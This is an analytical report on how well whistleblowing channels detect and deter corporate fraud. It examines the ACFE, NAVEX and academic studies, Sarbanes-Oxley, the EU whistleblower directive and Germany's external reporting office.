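By the best estimate, tips expose about 14% of all frauds, and tips from known employees expose about 8%. Tips still rank first among detection methods, but a company that relied on them alone would miss most frauds.

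The share of frauds uncovered by tips also depends on how well other detection methods work. In the middle column, tips uncover 14 frauds and other methods, including internal audit, uncover 19. If the company cut its audit budget and the other methods found only 9, the share for tips would rise from about 42% to 61% with no additional reports. A high share can therefore result from weak auditing as easily as from a good hotline.

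### Organizations with and without hotlines

Comparing organizations with and without a hotline at the time of the fraud gives more direct evidence. The median loss was $100,000 with a hotline and $150,000 without, and the median duration was 12 months with one and 17 without. (A chart elsewhere in the same report gives 11 months instead of 12.) Hotlines may well have helped, but ACFE made the same comparison for 17 other anti-fraud measures, and all 18 were associated with lower losses. The table shows six of them.

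| Measure | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Employee support programs | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
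| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

It's hard to believe that writing a code of conduct halves the cost of a fraud. Well-run organizations probably tend to have a code, a hotline, audits and other controls, so some of the reduction in losses associated with each is probably due to the others or to good management in general. Organizations with both a hotline and fraud training had a median loss of $85,000, compared with $175,000 for those with neither. The two measures may reinforce each other, or organizations with both may just be better run.

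Organizations with and without a hotline differ partly in size, since the survey's figures imply that more than half of those without one had fewer than 100 employees. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap in losses, because the median loss varied little with the number of employees. But small organizations were also less likely to have each of the other 17 measures.

The comparison would be unreliable even if the organizations were otherwise identical, because it includes only frauds that came to light. For example, five frauds might cause losses of $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000. If companies without a hotline discover only the $50,000, $150,000 and $400,000 frauds, the median detected loss is $150,000. If companies with a hotline discover all five, the median falls to $100,000, even though the hotline didn't reduce any of the losses. A hotline that exposed large,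 long-running frauds could instead raise the median and appear to make losses worse.

One of ACFE's conclusions about training shows how easily these comparisons mislead. ACFE reports that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that uncovered a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers worked at organizations that provided training and 29% worked at organizations that didn't. However, 67% of the surveyed organizations provided it, so even if training had no effect, about 67% of the whistleblowers would still have come from those organizations. After adjusting for this, a fraud at an organization with training was only about 1.2 times as likely to come to light through an employee's tip.

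A better test would be surprise audits of randomly chosen departments before and after an organization introduced a hotline, because they could also find frauds that nobody had reported.

### Who exposed large US corporate frauds

Employees play a smaller part in exposing frauds by large companies. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed those that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. After further checks, 216 alleged frauds remained.

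For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had triggered its exposure. That person was often not the one the media called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited a reporter at the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of all 216 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's management or board | 64 | 30% |
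| Employees | 26 | 12% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 10% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 10% |
| Media | 20 | 9% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 5% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 8% |

The paper's better-known figure for employees, 17%, leaves out the 64 cases that management or the board revealed. Employees rank first among the remaining groups, but by only four cases. The researchers inferred 17 of the short sellers' 22 cases from unusually sharp rises in bets against the companies' shares before the news broke.

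The 12% is about half the share of the examiners' cases that began with an employee's tip. But the two studies cover different stages, so the gap doesn't show that employees are half as useful against fraud by companies. The examiners' survey includes an employee's report if it led to a successful internal investigation, whereas the lawsuit study includes a fraud only if it became public and shareholders sued. If a company stopped a false entry after a hotline call and nobody outside heard about it, the lawsuit study would not include the case.

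The lawsuit study may also undercount employees among the frauds that became public. Some of the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves may have started with an internal report, though most coincided with a change of management or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts credited with exposing frauds.

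### What employees know that auditors don't

These problems don't undermine the main reason to expect useful reports from employees, which is that they learn about fraud through their ordinary work. An auditor has to search for it, mostly in records that the company supplies, and those records are often false. In the examiners' survey, the perpetrator had created fraudulent paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%, and only 11% of cases involved no concealment. An invoice from a nonexistent supplier may look normal to an auditor, but a clerk who knows that no goods arrived has reason to doubt it.

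The lawsuit study gives this argument some statistical support. Groups that had to rely on information from outside the company were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud than groups with inside access. But Dyck and colleagues classed auditors as well as employees as having inside access, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of employees' access. When they gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the advantage of inside access was no longer statistically clear, and the media's share of the 152 cases exposed by outsiders or employees rose from 13% to 24%. Journalists will apparently dig for information that an employee already has if the story is big enough.

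Employees who know about fraud don't always report it. Among frauds revealed by someone other than management or the board, employees exposed 7 of 17 (41%) in health care and 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to money. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, and the False Claims Act gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The successful claimants in the study received an average of $46.7 million.

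Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between health care and other industries is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Health care could differ in other ways, though the gap remained when the researchers controlled for regulation and for the typical number of management layers in the industry. If rewards explain the gap, many employees in other industries probably knew about frauds and kept quiet. They had reason to fear retaliation, since 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. But these rewards go to people who take their information to the government, so the result doesn't show that employees would report more to a company hotline if it paid them.

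The study also covers frauds from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed companies to give employees a channel for raising accounting concerns anonymously. Among frauds not revealed by management or the board, employees exposed 21 of the 114 that ended before the act (18%) and 5 of the 38 that ended after it (13%). But auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which reduced the share left for everyone else. Without the auditors' cases, employees' share fell only from 20% to 17%. Five cases are too few to tell whether the new channels had any effect.

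## Whether companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits and fines

American listed companies that receive more reports through their internal hotlines tend to face fewer large lawsuits and pay less in government fines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found this in nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies. Theirs was the first academic study to link hotline use with what later happens to a company. The result is good evidence against treating many reports as a sign of a troubled company, but much weaker evidence that the reports prevented any lawsuits.

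### What the study compared

NAVEX gave Stubben and Welch records of the reports but withheld names and the reporters' own words. The records included what each report was about, how the reporter had learned of the problem, how long it had been going on, how often managers opened the report and how the case ended. Stubben and Welch compared these records with data on material lawsuits, meaning suits large enough to matter to investors, and with data on government fines from the research group Good Jobs First.

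The researchers measured how actively a company used its hotline in three ways: the number of reports, the amount of information in each one, and how often managers reviewed them. They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how outcomes varied with hotline use among companies that were similar in other measured respects. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019), Welch says they focused on listed companies because public data let them control for other differences.

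Companies with active hotlines were older and more profitable than the rest, according to *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, the researchers' summary of a 2018 draft on CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies used their hotlines less if their managers were well protected from shareholders or their accounts showed signs of earnings manipulation. Fast-growing companies also used them less, according to *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* (Stubben and Welch, 2018).

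### How large the difference is

In the 2018 summary, an increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies vary, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 8.9% lower total settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. If use followed a bell curve, an increase of that size would take a company from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile.

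The difference in lawsuits is small. A company that would otherwise expect three lawsuits would expect about 2.9 using the one-year figure, or 2.8 using the three-year figure. The difference in settlements is larger. A company that would otherwise expect to pay $10 million over three years would expect to pay about $8 million. Companies with active hotlines may be avoiding the most expensive disputes, but a few very large settlements can also change the total a lot.

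These percentages come from an early version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives slightly different one-year figures from 2018, 3.8% for lawsuits and 9.1% for settlements. The published article covers more companies, adds government fines and bases its main result on the number of reports rather than all three measures of use. The association runs in the same direction as in the drafts, but the draft percentages shouldn't be treated as the published estimates.

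Welch said in the 2019 interview that companies in the second-lowest tenth by hotline use had fines at least $5 million to $6 million lower than those in the lowest tenth, controlling for year and industry. With 1,000 companies, each tenth contains about 100, so a single $500 million fine could produce a $5 million gap in a simple average. The comparison also doesn't cover companies in the middle, whose boards are more likely to wonder whether they have too many reports.

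### Three explanations for the same reports

Welch says he had expected the opposite result, because more reports would seem to mean more problems. He and Stubben argue that if this were the main explanation, companies with more reports would also face more lawsuits. Since those companies faced fewer, the number of reports must depend heavily on how willing employees are to report and how much the company encourages them.

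That part of the argument is persuasive. The number of reports equals the number of problems multiplied by the share that employees report. If that share were the same everywhere, companies with more reports would have more problems and, other things being equal, more lawsuits. But a negative association has at least two possible explanations, and only one requires the hotline to prevent anything. The table uses invented numbers to compare two companies under each explanation.

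| Explanation | Company with fewer reports | Company with more reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports track problems; 5% of problems lead to lawsuits | 100 problems, 40 reports, 5 lawsuits | 200 problems, 80 reports, 10 lawsuits |
| Reporting prevents lawsuits; 5% of unreported problems lead to lawsuits, and no reported ones do | 100 problems, 20 reports, 4 lawsuits | 100 problems, 60 reports, 2 lawsuits |
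| Good management brings fewer problems and more reporting; 4% of problems lead to lawsuits, reported or not | 100 problems, 20 reports, 4 lawsuits | 50 problems, 30 reports, 2 lawsuits |

The study's results are evidence against the explanation in the top row, but they can't easily distinguish between the other two, in which the company with more reports has half as many lawsuits. Good managers may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as paying people correctly and firing them fairly. Larger and more profitable companies also have more to spend on governance, as Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* points out. Researchers can control for profits much more easily than for how decently managers treat their staff.

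The risk of lawsuits may also affect the number of reports. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see hotline records as a paper trail that opponents could subpoena. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to discourage reports. Comparing reports with lawsuits in later years only partly solves this problem, because a company at high risk of lawsuits one year probably still is the next.

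The researchers also found no association between active hotline use and reports to regulators. They take this as further evidence that a busy hotline doesn't indicate more misconduct. But if internal reports were solving problems that employees would otherwise have taken to a regulator, companies with active hotlines should have had fewer external reports. The result doesn't clearly support either conclusion, because external reports may be too rare to show a pattern, or two opposite effects may cancel out.

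Even if hotlines reduce lawsuits, they may not reduce harm to the same extent. A company that hears about a problem early can fix it, but it can instead settle quietly or prepare a better defense. Lawsuits and fines are still a better measure than the company's own substantiation rate, because the company doesn't decide whether a court or regulator takes up a case.

### Mostly human resources complaints

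The study compares companies that use their hotlines more with companies that use them less. All of them had a hotline, so the study can't estimate the effect of setting one up.

The finding is also weak evidence about accounting fraud, because accounting and financial concerns made up only 0.7% of the two million reports. That is about 14,000 reports, or roughly 14 per company over the whole period. Human resources issues made up 54.9%, business integrity 15.7%, misuse of assets 11.8% and workplace safety 8.1%. If more reports do prevent lawsuits, the prevented suits are more likely to be about discrimination or harassment than about false accounts.

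The content of reports may matter more than their number. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) describes a later study of the same kind of data, which found that secondhand reports were more likely than firsthand ones to provide information that helped prevent lawsuits and fines. Welch and Stubben suggest that people with firsthand knowledge often report minor personal problems, such as a broken thermostat, while secondhand reports more often implicate a colleague in something serious.

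Reports with few details were also particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told the researchers that some employees leave out details to find out who will respond before they say more. The finding about less detailed reports seems to conflict with the 2018 draft, which counted more information per report as a sign of a more active hotline. Both findings could be true, since the draft combined detail with other measures, but it's unclear which aspects of hotline use are valuable. The findings also suggest that companies shouldn't dismiss a short or secondhand report before speaking to the person who made it.

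### What happens when a company aims for a number

Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many executives aim for zero reports. Welch points out that a company can easily do this by hiding the hotline's phone number.

Aiming for a high number of reports would be just as unwise. Welch concedes that encouraging reports will bring in frivolous ones, and repeats a NAVEX colleague's examples of calls about stray cats in the parking lot and a shortage of donuts on Donut Day. A manager whose bonus depended on report volume could earn it by asking staff for trivial complaints. In *Strength in Numbers*, a white paper based on the research, NAVEX promises evidence that reporting systems reduce risk and "drive profitability". But the study found only an association, and more profitable companies may spend more on their hotlines.

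A project in Bangladesh shows how much promotion can change the number of reports. Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025) worked with Amader Kotha, an independent helpline that clothing brands fund for garment workers. Trainers visited 167 factories to tell workers about it. Calls about non-urgent issues, including verbal abuse and most pay problems, rose by 44%. Calls about urgent issues, including physical and sexual harassment, did not increase. Workplace problems are unlikely to have grown by 44% just after the training, so most of the increase probably came from greater awareness.

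The result for urgent issues is less certain. Before the study, each factory averaged 0.014 urgent calls a month, or one in about six years. All 167 factories together would have averaged two or three a month, so the researchers could easily have missed a real increase. The 44% increase also comes from comparing calls before and after training, since factories in every group of the experiment were trained. The researchers randomized access to a reporting escrow, which holds a worker's report until enough others have made the same complaint. An escrow could help people who are afraid to report first, but it could also delay an investigation if nobody else comes forward. Workers in 105 of the trained factories heard about the escrow as well as the helpline, which may have contributed to the increase.

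In March 2025, Boudreau and colleagues did not yet have results for the escrow. The wider project aims to find out whether a change in hotline calls reflects a change in misconduct or only in reporting, which researchers can't tell from call records alone. According to G²LM|LIC's *Whistleblowing and Worker Wellbeing*, the project combines those records with surveys and an anonymous vote in which workers report employers' misconduct.

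### A randomized test of a channel inside a company

Random assignment helps separate a channel's effect from that of good management, because chance determines who gets access. *Sotto Voce* (Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, 2022) used this method to study an internal channel at two garment factories near Delhi. Workers could text the human resources department anonymously, and staff could reply without seeing their phone numbers. A randomly chosen half of about 7,000 workers received a 45-minute training session on the tool. The other half could also use it but received no training.

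Around 5% of the trained workers used the tool, compared with almost none of the others. But trained workers were about 10% less likely to quit over the following eight months and were absent about 5% less. The result for quitting is only weakly significant, and is not significant without controls for age, education and time at the company. The researchers think workers valued knowing that they could complain if they needed to. If so, the number of reports can greatly understate what a channel is worth to employees.

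Adhvaryu and colleagues did not measure misconduct, so the experiment can't show whether the channel reduced it. The experiment may also miss some of the channel's benefits. If a text message led the company to discipline an abusive supervisor, trained and untrained workers on that production line would both benefit, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the improvement. Researchers would have to assign whole factories, as the Bangladesh project does, rather than individual workers to measure that effect.

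A channel could also do harm if the company doesn't act on reports. The laboratory experiment *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested internal systems with mild and hesitant punishment, which it describes as usual in practice. It warns that a system can create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. Laboratory participants don't risk their careers, but the warning fits the cases where executives received reports and did nothing.

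### Stronger evidence about reports to outsiders

Researchers have better evidence that external whistleblowing deters misconduct, because changes in the law and court decisions affect some companies and not others. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies whose employees had made allegations to the US government misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies for at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the sample was 317 listed companies whose employees had complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration of retaliation between 2003 and 2010.

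The allegations may have led managers to behave better, but conduct might also have improved without them. Employees are most likely to complain when misconduct is unusually bad, and unusually bad periods often end on their own. The comparison with similar companies reduces this problem only if those companies were going through an equally bad period.

Berger and Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) avoids this problem by studying the SEC's whistleblower reward program, a legal change that took effect in 2011 and didn't depend on what any one company had done. State laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud against a state already covered some companies, because the state could count as a victim if its pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts. Berger and Lee compared these companies with companies that were newly exposed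 to whistleblower rewards.

The probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% more at the newly exposed companies. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud. Using that figure, Berger and Lee calculate that the program prevented fraud at 1.9% of companies, so about nine in every 100 would be committing fraud instead of 11. They also find that exposure to the state laws reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, with a stronger effect where whistleblowers stood to gain more money.

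However, Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* explains that they measured fraud indirectly, using the F-score, which estimates the risk of misstatement from a company's financial statements. The F-score doesn't depend on fraud being detected, which matters because whistleblowers could expose more fraud even as managers committed less. But a company could lower its score by making its accounts look more ordinary while hiding fraud elsewhere. The study is good evidence that managers changed their financial reporting when outside whistleblowers became more of a threat, and somewhat weaker evidence about how much fraud this prevented.

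Berger and Lee suggest that honest managers also responded by tightening controls to find problems before a whistleblower took them to the SEC. An internal hotline is one way to find those problems, so the threat of external reporting may make companies take internal reports more seriously. If so, a hotline would work less well at a company whose employees had no outside agency to report to.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested whether larger rewards lead employees to bypass the company, as critics worry, using more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions increased the potential rewards in some parts of the country but not others. Whistleblowers in the affected districts then filed 6.9% more lawsuits, but the share who had first reported internally did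 not fall. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and a larger share ended in settlements, so the extra lawsuits don't appear to have been mostly baseless.

In this study, more lawsuits are a sign of success, whereas Stubben and Welch treat fewer lawsuits as a sign of success. Both interpretations can be right, because a lawsuit shows that something went wrong and that somebody is trying to fix it.

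Dey and colleagues' finding doesn't fully answer the critics, because they could see only people who eventually sued and can't tell whether rewards discouraged other employees from using internal channels. Stubben and Welch found that accounting concerns made up a smaller share of hotline reports after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced the SEC rewards in 2010. Some employees may have gone to the SEC instead, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of reports grew faster. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which very large rewards reduce whistleblowing, because companies share less information internally and employees no longer learn enough to report a problem. The model doesn't show that current rewards are large enough to cause this.

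In the False Claims Act lawsuits, whistleblowers said that most companies ignored the problem, 10% tried to cover it up and only 6% opened an internal investigation. These are one side's accounts of cases that ended in court, so they greatly overstate how often internal reporting fails. But they help explain why the threat of an outside report could change managers' behavior when an internal report had not.

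## Laws that require a reporting channel: Sarbanes-Oxley and the EU directive

Many companies have a hotline because the law requires one. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have a channel for complaints about their accounts. A 2019 European Union directive, which member states had to write into their own laws, requires every private employer with 50 or more workers to have a reporting channel. Both laws led companies to set up channels, but there is much less evidence that the laws led employees to use them.

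### Complaints to the audit committee

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Section 301 requires audit committees to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. NACD's *Sample Audit Committee Whistleblower Policy* (2010), a template for company directors, quotes the SEC's Rule 10A-3, which says employees must be able to raise concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that doesn't comply with the rule, according to the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The exchanges had until December 1, 2003 to get their own rules approved, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees*, and most listed companies had to comply during 2004.

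Section 301 mainly addresses the third link in the reporting chain, getting the report to someone independent. It also helps with the fourth, because the U.S. Code lets the audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. If Sherron Watkins's letter had gone to Enron's audit committee under these rules, the directors could have given it to a law firm that had no part in the deals. But the law doesn't specify who must receive complaints first, so a committee can let management open them and decide which ones directors see.

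Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) points out that neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor its implementing rules say what the audit committee must do with a complaint. Section 301 doesn't require a company to test the line, publish the number of complaints or tell employees what became of them. A company could technically comply by setting up an email address that nobody uses, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

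Section 301 doesn't cover complaints about harassment, product safety or other non-financial matters, so it applies to only about one in 23 of the reports that the median organization in NAVEX's data receives. It also doesn't require private companies, such as Theranos, to have a channel.

In *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee*, Lipman calls the hotlines that Sarbanes-Oxley requires largely ineffective. The paper also cites a 2011 survey in which more than one in three witnesses to misconduct did not report it. That survey covered US employees in general, not just those at listed companies, so it can't show whether the mandate made a difference.

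### Retaliation claims under section 806

Section 806 of the act gives employees of listed companies a remedy if their employer retaliates against them for reporting suspected fraud. It covers reports to a supervisor as well as reports to a federal agency or Congress. An employee complains first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, and may take the case to a federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. An employee who wins can get the job back, along with lost pay plus interest and legal costs.

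Few early claimants won under Sarbanes-Oxley. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. It found that only 3.6% of claimants won at the first stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed won on appeal. Moberly attributed the low success rate partly to officials reading the law narrowly, for example on which companies it covered. The rate was still low in 2008, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had ruled for the employee in 17 of the 1,273 complaints filed since 2002, or 1.3%, and had dismissed 841.

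These rates understate how many employees got some remedy, because those with strong claims may settle before a ruling. Some of the dismissed claims were presumably weak. But 1,273 complaints in six years is only about 200 a year across all listed companies, so a manager considering punishing an employee had little reason to expect a claim, and even less reason to expect to lose one.

The law has since become more favorable to employees. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act extended the deadline for complaints from 90 to 180 days and made clear that section 806 covers subsidiaries of listed companies. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS* that employees don't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. They only have to show that their report contributed to the employer's decision to act against them, and the employer must then show that it would have done the same without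 the report. These changes should raise the success rate, but we can't tell by how much from the early figures.

### What the EU directive requires

The directive covers many more employers and more kinds of misconduct than Sarbanes-Oxley does. The table is based partly on DLA Piper's *Whistleblowing*, a law firm's guide for employers.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a channel | Companies listed on a US exchange | Private employers with at least 50 workers, and public bodies |
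| What it must cover | Accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing | Breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, the environment and public procurement |
| Who is responsible for reports | The audit committee | An impartial person or department |
| Anonymous reports | The company must accept them from employees | Each member state decides |
| Response to the reporter | No deadline | Acknowledgment within seven days, feedback within three months |
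| Proof of retaliation | The employee shows that the report contributed; the employer must then justify its action | The employer must show that its action had other, justified grounds |

The deadlines address a weakness that Soltes and Vandekerckhove both describe, that employees seldom learn what became of their reports. The directive requires the company to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why, but a company can meet the three-month deadline by saying that an investigation is under way. According to NAVEX, the median organization based in Europe closed its cases in 51 days in 2025, 18 days faster than the year before. Many companies should therefore be able to report a result within three months, although NAVEX warns that some closed cases are unresolved.

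The handler must be impartial but can still be a department that answers to the chief executive, unlike an audit committee. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) reports that Italy's anti-corruption agency issued guidelines in November 2025 requiring the handler to be independent and specifically trained. The guidelines also allow a company to appoint an outside provider or its parent company as the handler.

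Employees may also skip the internal channel and report directly to a public authority. Under the directive, member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem and the employee doesn't fear retaliation, but they can't require it. Letting employees go directly to an authority could reduce the number of internal reports, or it could make companies take them more seriously, as Berger and Lee suggest the SEC's reward program did. Unlike the SEC, European authorities generally don't pay for information.

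The directive could leave some of the most common reporting unprotected. According to Cleary Gottlieb, a labor court in Braunschweig, Germany, ruled in June 2025 that the German law protects employees who use the designated channels but not those who tell a supervisor. An appeal was pending in January 2026. More than half of the people who called the British advice line had gone to their line manager first. If the ruling stands, a German employee who goes to a manager first may lose the law's protection without knowing it.

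### Late and incomplete national laws

Member states had until December 17, 2021 to pass their laws, and only three did so on time. Eight more followed in 2022 and 13 in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937 on the protection of persons* (2024). Poland's law took effect in September 2024. In March 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union fined Germany, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Luxembourg and Estonia for their delay. It had already fined Poland.

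Many of the laws also depart from the directive. The Commission found that most states had wrongly transposed some part of the rules on internal procedures, such as the duty to follow up reports diligently or the time limit for acknowledging them. Several states required employees to report internally first, and a few took account of the reporter's motives, which the directive treats as irrelevant. About half of the laws dealt with anonymous reports, and most of those required at least the authorities to accept them. By April 2026 all 27 states had a law, but none was fully compliant, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). It also reports that the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of the laws.

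The Commission's 2024 report compares legal texts. It doesn't examine how the laws work in practice, because the Commission thought the laws were too new and it had too little information. A wider evaluation is meant to examine that. According to Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*, the evaluation was due by the end of 2026 and covers, among other things, whether the directive has encouraged reporting and whether its benefits justify its costs. National experts met in Brussels on November 27, 2026, to discuss the supporting study's preliminary findings, as reported in *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

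The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, visited five countries to assess the directive. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* concludes that the new laws generally brought clearer rules and stronger channels but left major gaps in practice. NEIWA (2026), a network of national whistleblowing authorities, says in a submission that the directive's impact has been uneven across member states. Both assessments rely largely on the experience of people who work with the law or have used it, which is useful for finding faults but can't show whether misconduct has fallen.

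The Commission's early call for evidence has a more obvious selection bias. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that more than half of the 74 submissions came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences. Nowers and Terracol, who campaign for whistleblower protection, fear that the evaluation will lead to weaker rules, and they expect businesses to ask for the threshold to rise from 50 employees to 250. Whether that change is justified depends on how much the channels at smaller companies achieve, and the evidence is thinnest for those companies.

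### Whether Europeans report more than before

The median organization based in Europe received 0.53 reports per 100 employees in 2022 and 0.77 in 2025, according to NAVEX. Most member states introduced their laws during this period. But reports also increased in North America, from 1.65 to 1.86, without a new mandate of this kind. The European increase is much larger in percentage terms (45% against 13%) but only slightly larger in absolute terms (0.24 reports against 0.21). If a trend common to both regions added about 0.2 reports per 100 employees in each, it accounts for almost all of the European rise, and little can be attributed to the directive. If the trend instead raised volumes by 13% in each region, it accounts for less than a third of the European rise.

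Figures for Europe also vary with the definition and the edition:

- **Location.** NAVEX sorts some figures by where the company has its headquarters and others by where the report came from. Workplace conduct makes up 50% of reports in the median organization based in Europe, but 59% of reports made from Europe.
- **Channels.** European organizations that record only phone and web reports had a median of 0.50 per 100 employees in 2025. Those that record reports from all sources had a median of 0.95.
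- **Rounding.** NAVEX added a decimal place in 2023. With one decimal place, the increase from 0.53 to 0.77 would appear as an increase from 0.5 to 0.8, or 60%.

The gap between 0.50 and 0.95 is larger than the increase since 2022. A company that started logging conversations with managers because of the directive could therefore report a large rise even if its employees spoke up no more often than before.

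The data also include few of the smaller employers that the directive covers, because most receive fewer than the 10 reports a year that NAVEX requires. If the directive led many smaller companies to buy NAVEX's service, only those with unusually high report volumes would enter the data. The European median could then rise even if the volume at every existing client stayed the same.

Counts of reports to public authorities are also inconclusive. According to Cleary Gottlieb, France's anti-corruption agency received almost twice as many whistleblower reports in 2024 as in 2023, and it referred 17 of the 2024 reports to prosecutors, up from 11 the year before. The UK, which left the EU before it had to implement the directive, offers a rough comparison. Its financial regulator received 1,124 new whistleblower reports in the year to March 2024 and 1,131 the following year. France's new law may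 have contributed to the increase there by making the agency an official external channel. But the two agencies deal with different kinds of misconduct, and France already required companies with more than 50 employees to have an internal channel.

Other UK figures show that reporting can also rise sharply without the directive. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, describes a large increase in whistleblowing claims at employment tribunals. Experts disagree about whether the cause is better protection and speak-up channels, worse corporate governance, or AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. AI tools would also make it quicker to fill in web forms on the continent, so they could raise volumes there at the same time as the new laws.

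### Germany's external reporting office

*Corporate Control Through External Whistleblowing* (Kölbel, 2026), the most detailed study of the directive's effects, examines reports that employees make to an outside office. Germany set up this central office in July 2023 for employees who don't want to use their employer's channel or have tried it without success. The office checks whether a report is plausible and falls under the law, and then passes it to a prosecutor or regulator. Kölbel analyzed the office's records of all 2,212 reports from its first 18 months. The office's staff also filled in a longer form on every seventh case, 272 in all, because the law did not allow an outsider to read the files.

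| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Received by the end of 2024 | 2,212 |
| Completed by the office by February 2025 | 1,216 |
| Passed to a prosecutor or regulator | 298 |
| Known to have led to an investigation | 115 |
| Investigation known to have ended | 50 |
| Known to have led to a regulatory measure | 7 |
| Known to have led to a prosecution or penalty | 0 |

The number of reports is small for a country with about 92,500 companies of at least 50 employees. About 60% of the sampled reports came from companies, which implies roughly one report a year for every 100 companies of that size. Germany's financial regulator alone receives more than 1,000 reports a year in its field.

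Seven measures is a minimum, because prosecutors and regulators only occasionally told the office what they had done, and nearly half of all reports were still open. In 2024 German prosecutors brought a charge or took an equivalent step in 15.8% of the cases they completed. If that rate applied to the 25 investigations prosecutors are known to have closed, the chance that none would lead to a charge would be about one in 70. However, the first cases to close are often the easiest to dismiss, and stronger ones may take years. Kölbel's figures show that the office achieved little in its first 18 months, but it is too early to tell how many of those reports will eventually matter.

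The office closed 918 cases without passing them on. In 59% of them the German whistleblower law didn't apply, for instance because the report concerned a dispute with a neighbor, and another 13% lacked evidence. In an unknown number of the remaining 28%, the office stopped to protect the reporter. A prosecutor who receives a case can ask for the reporter's name, and the company may then find it in the file. The office therefore asks reporters whether they accept this risk. If they refuse or never answer, as many do, the office usually closes the case unless it is very important.

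Kölbel suggests that the internal channels the directive requires may be taking reports away from the office, but the sample offers limited support for this. The office knew what the reporter had done before contacting it in only 91 of the 272 cases. Of those 91 reporters, 41 had told a superior and only six had used an internal reporting office. The sample would look the same whether internal channels were resolving many cases or employees hardly used them.

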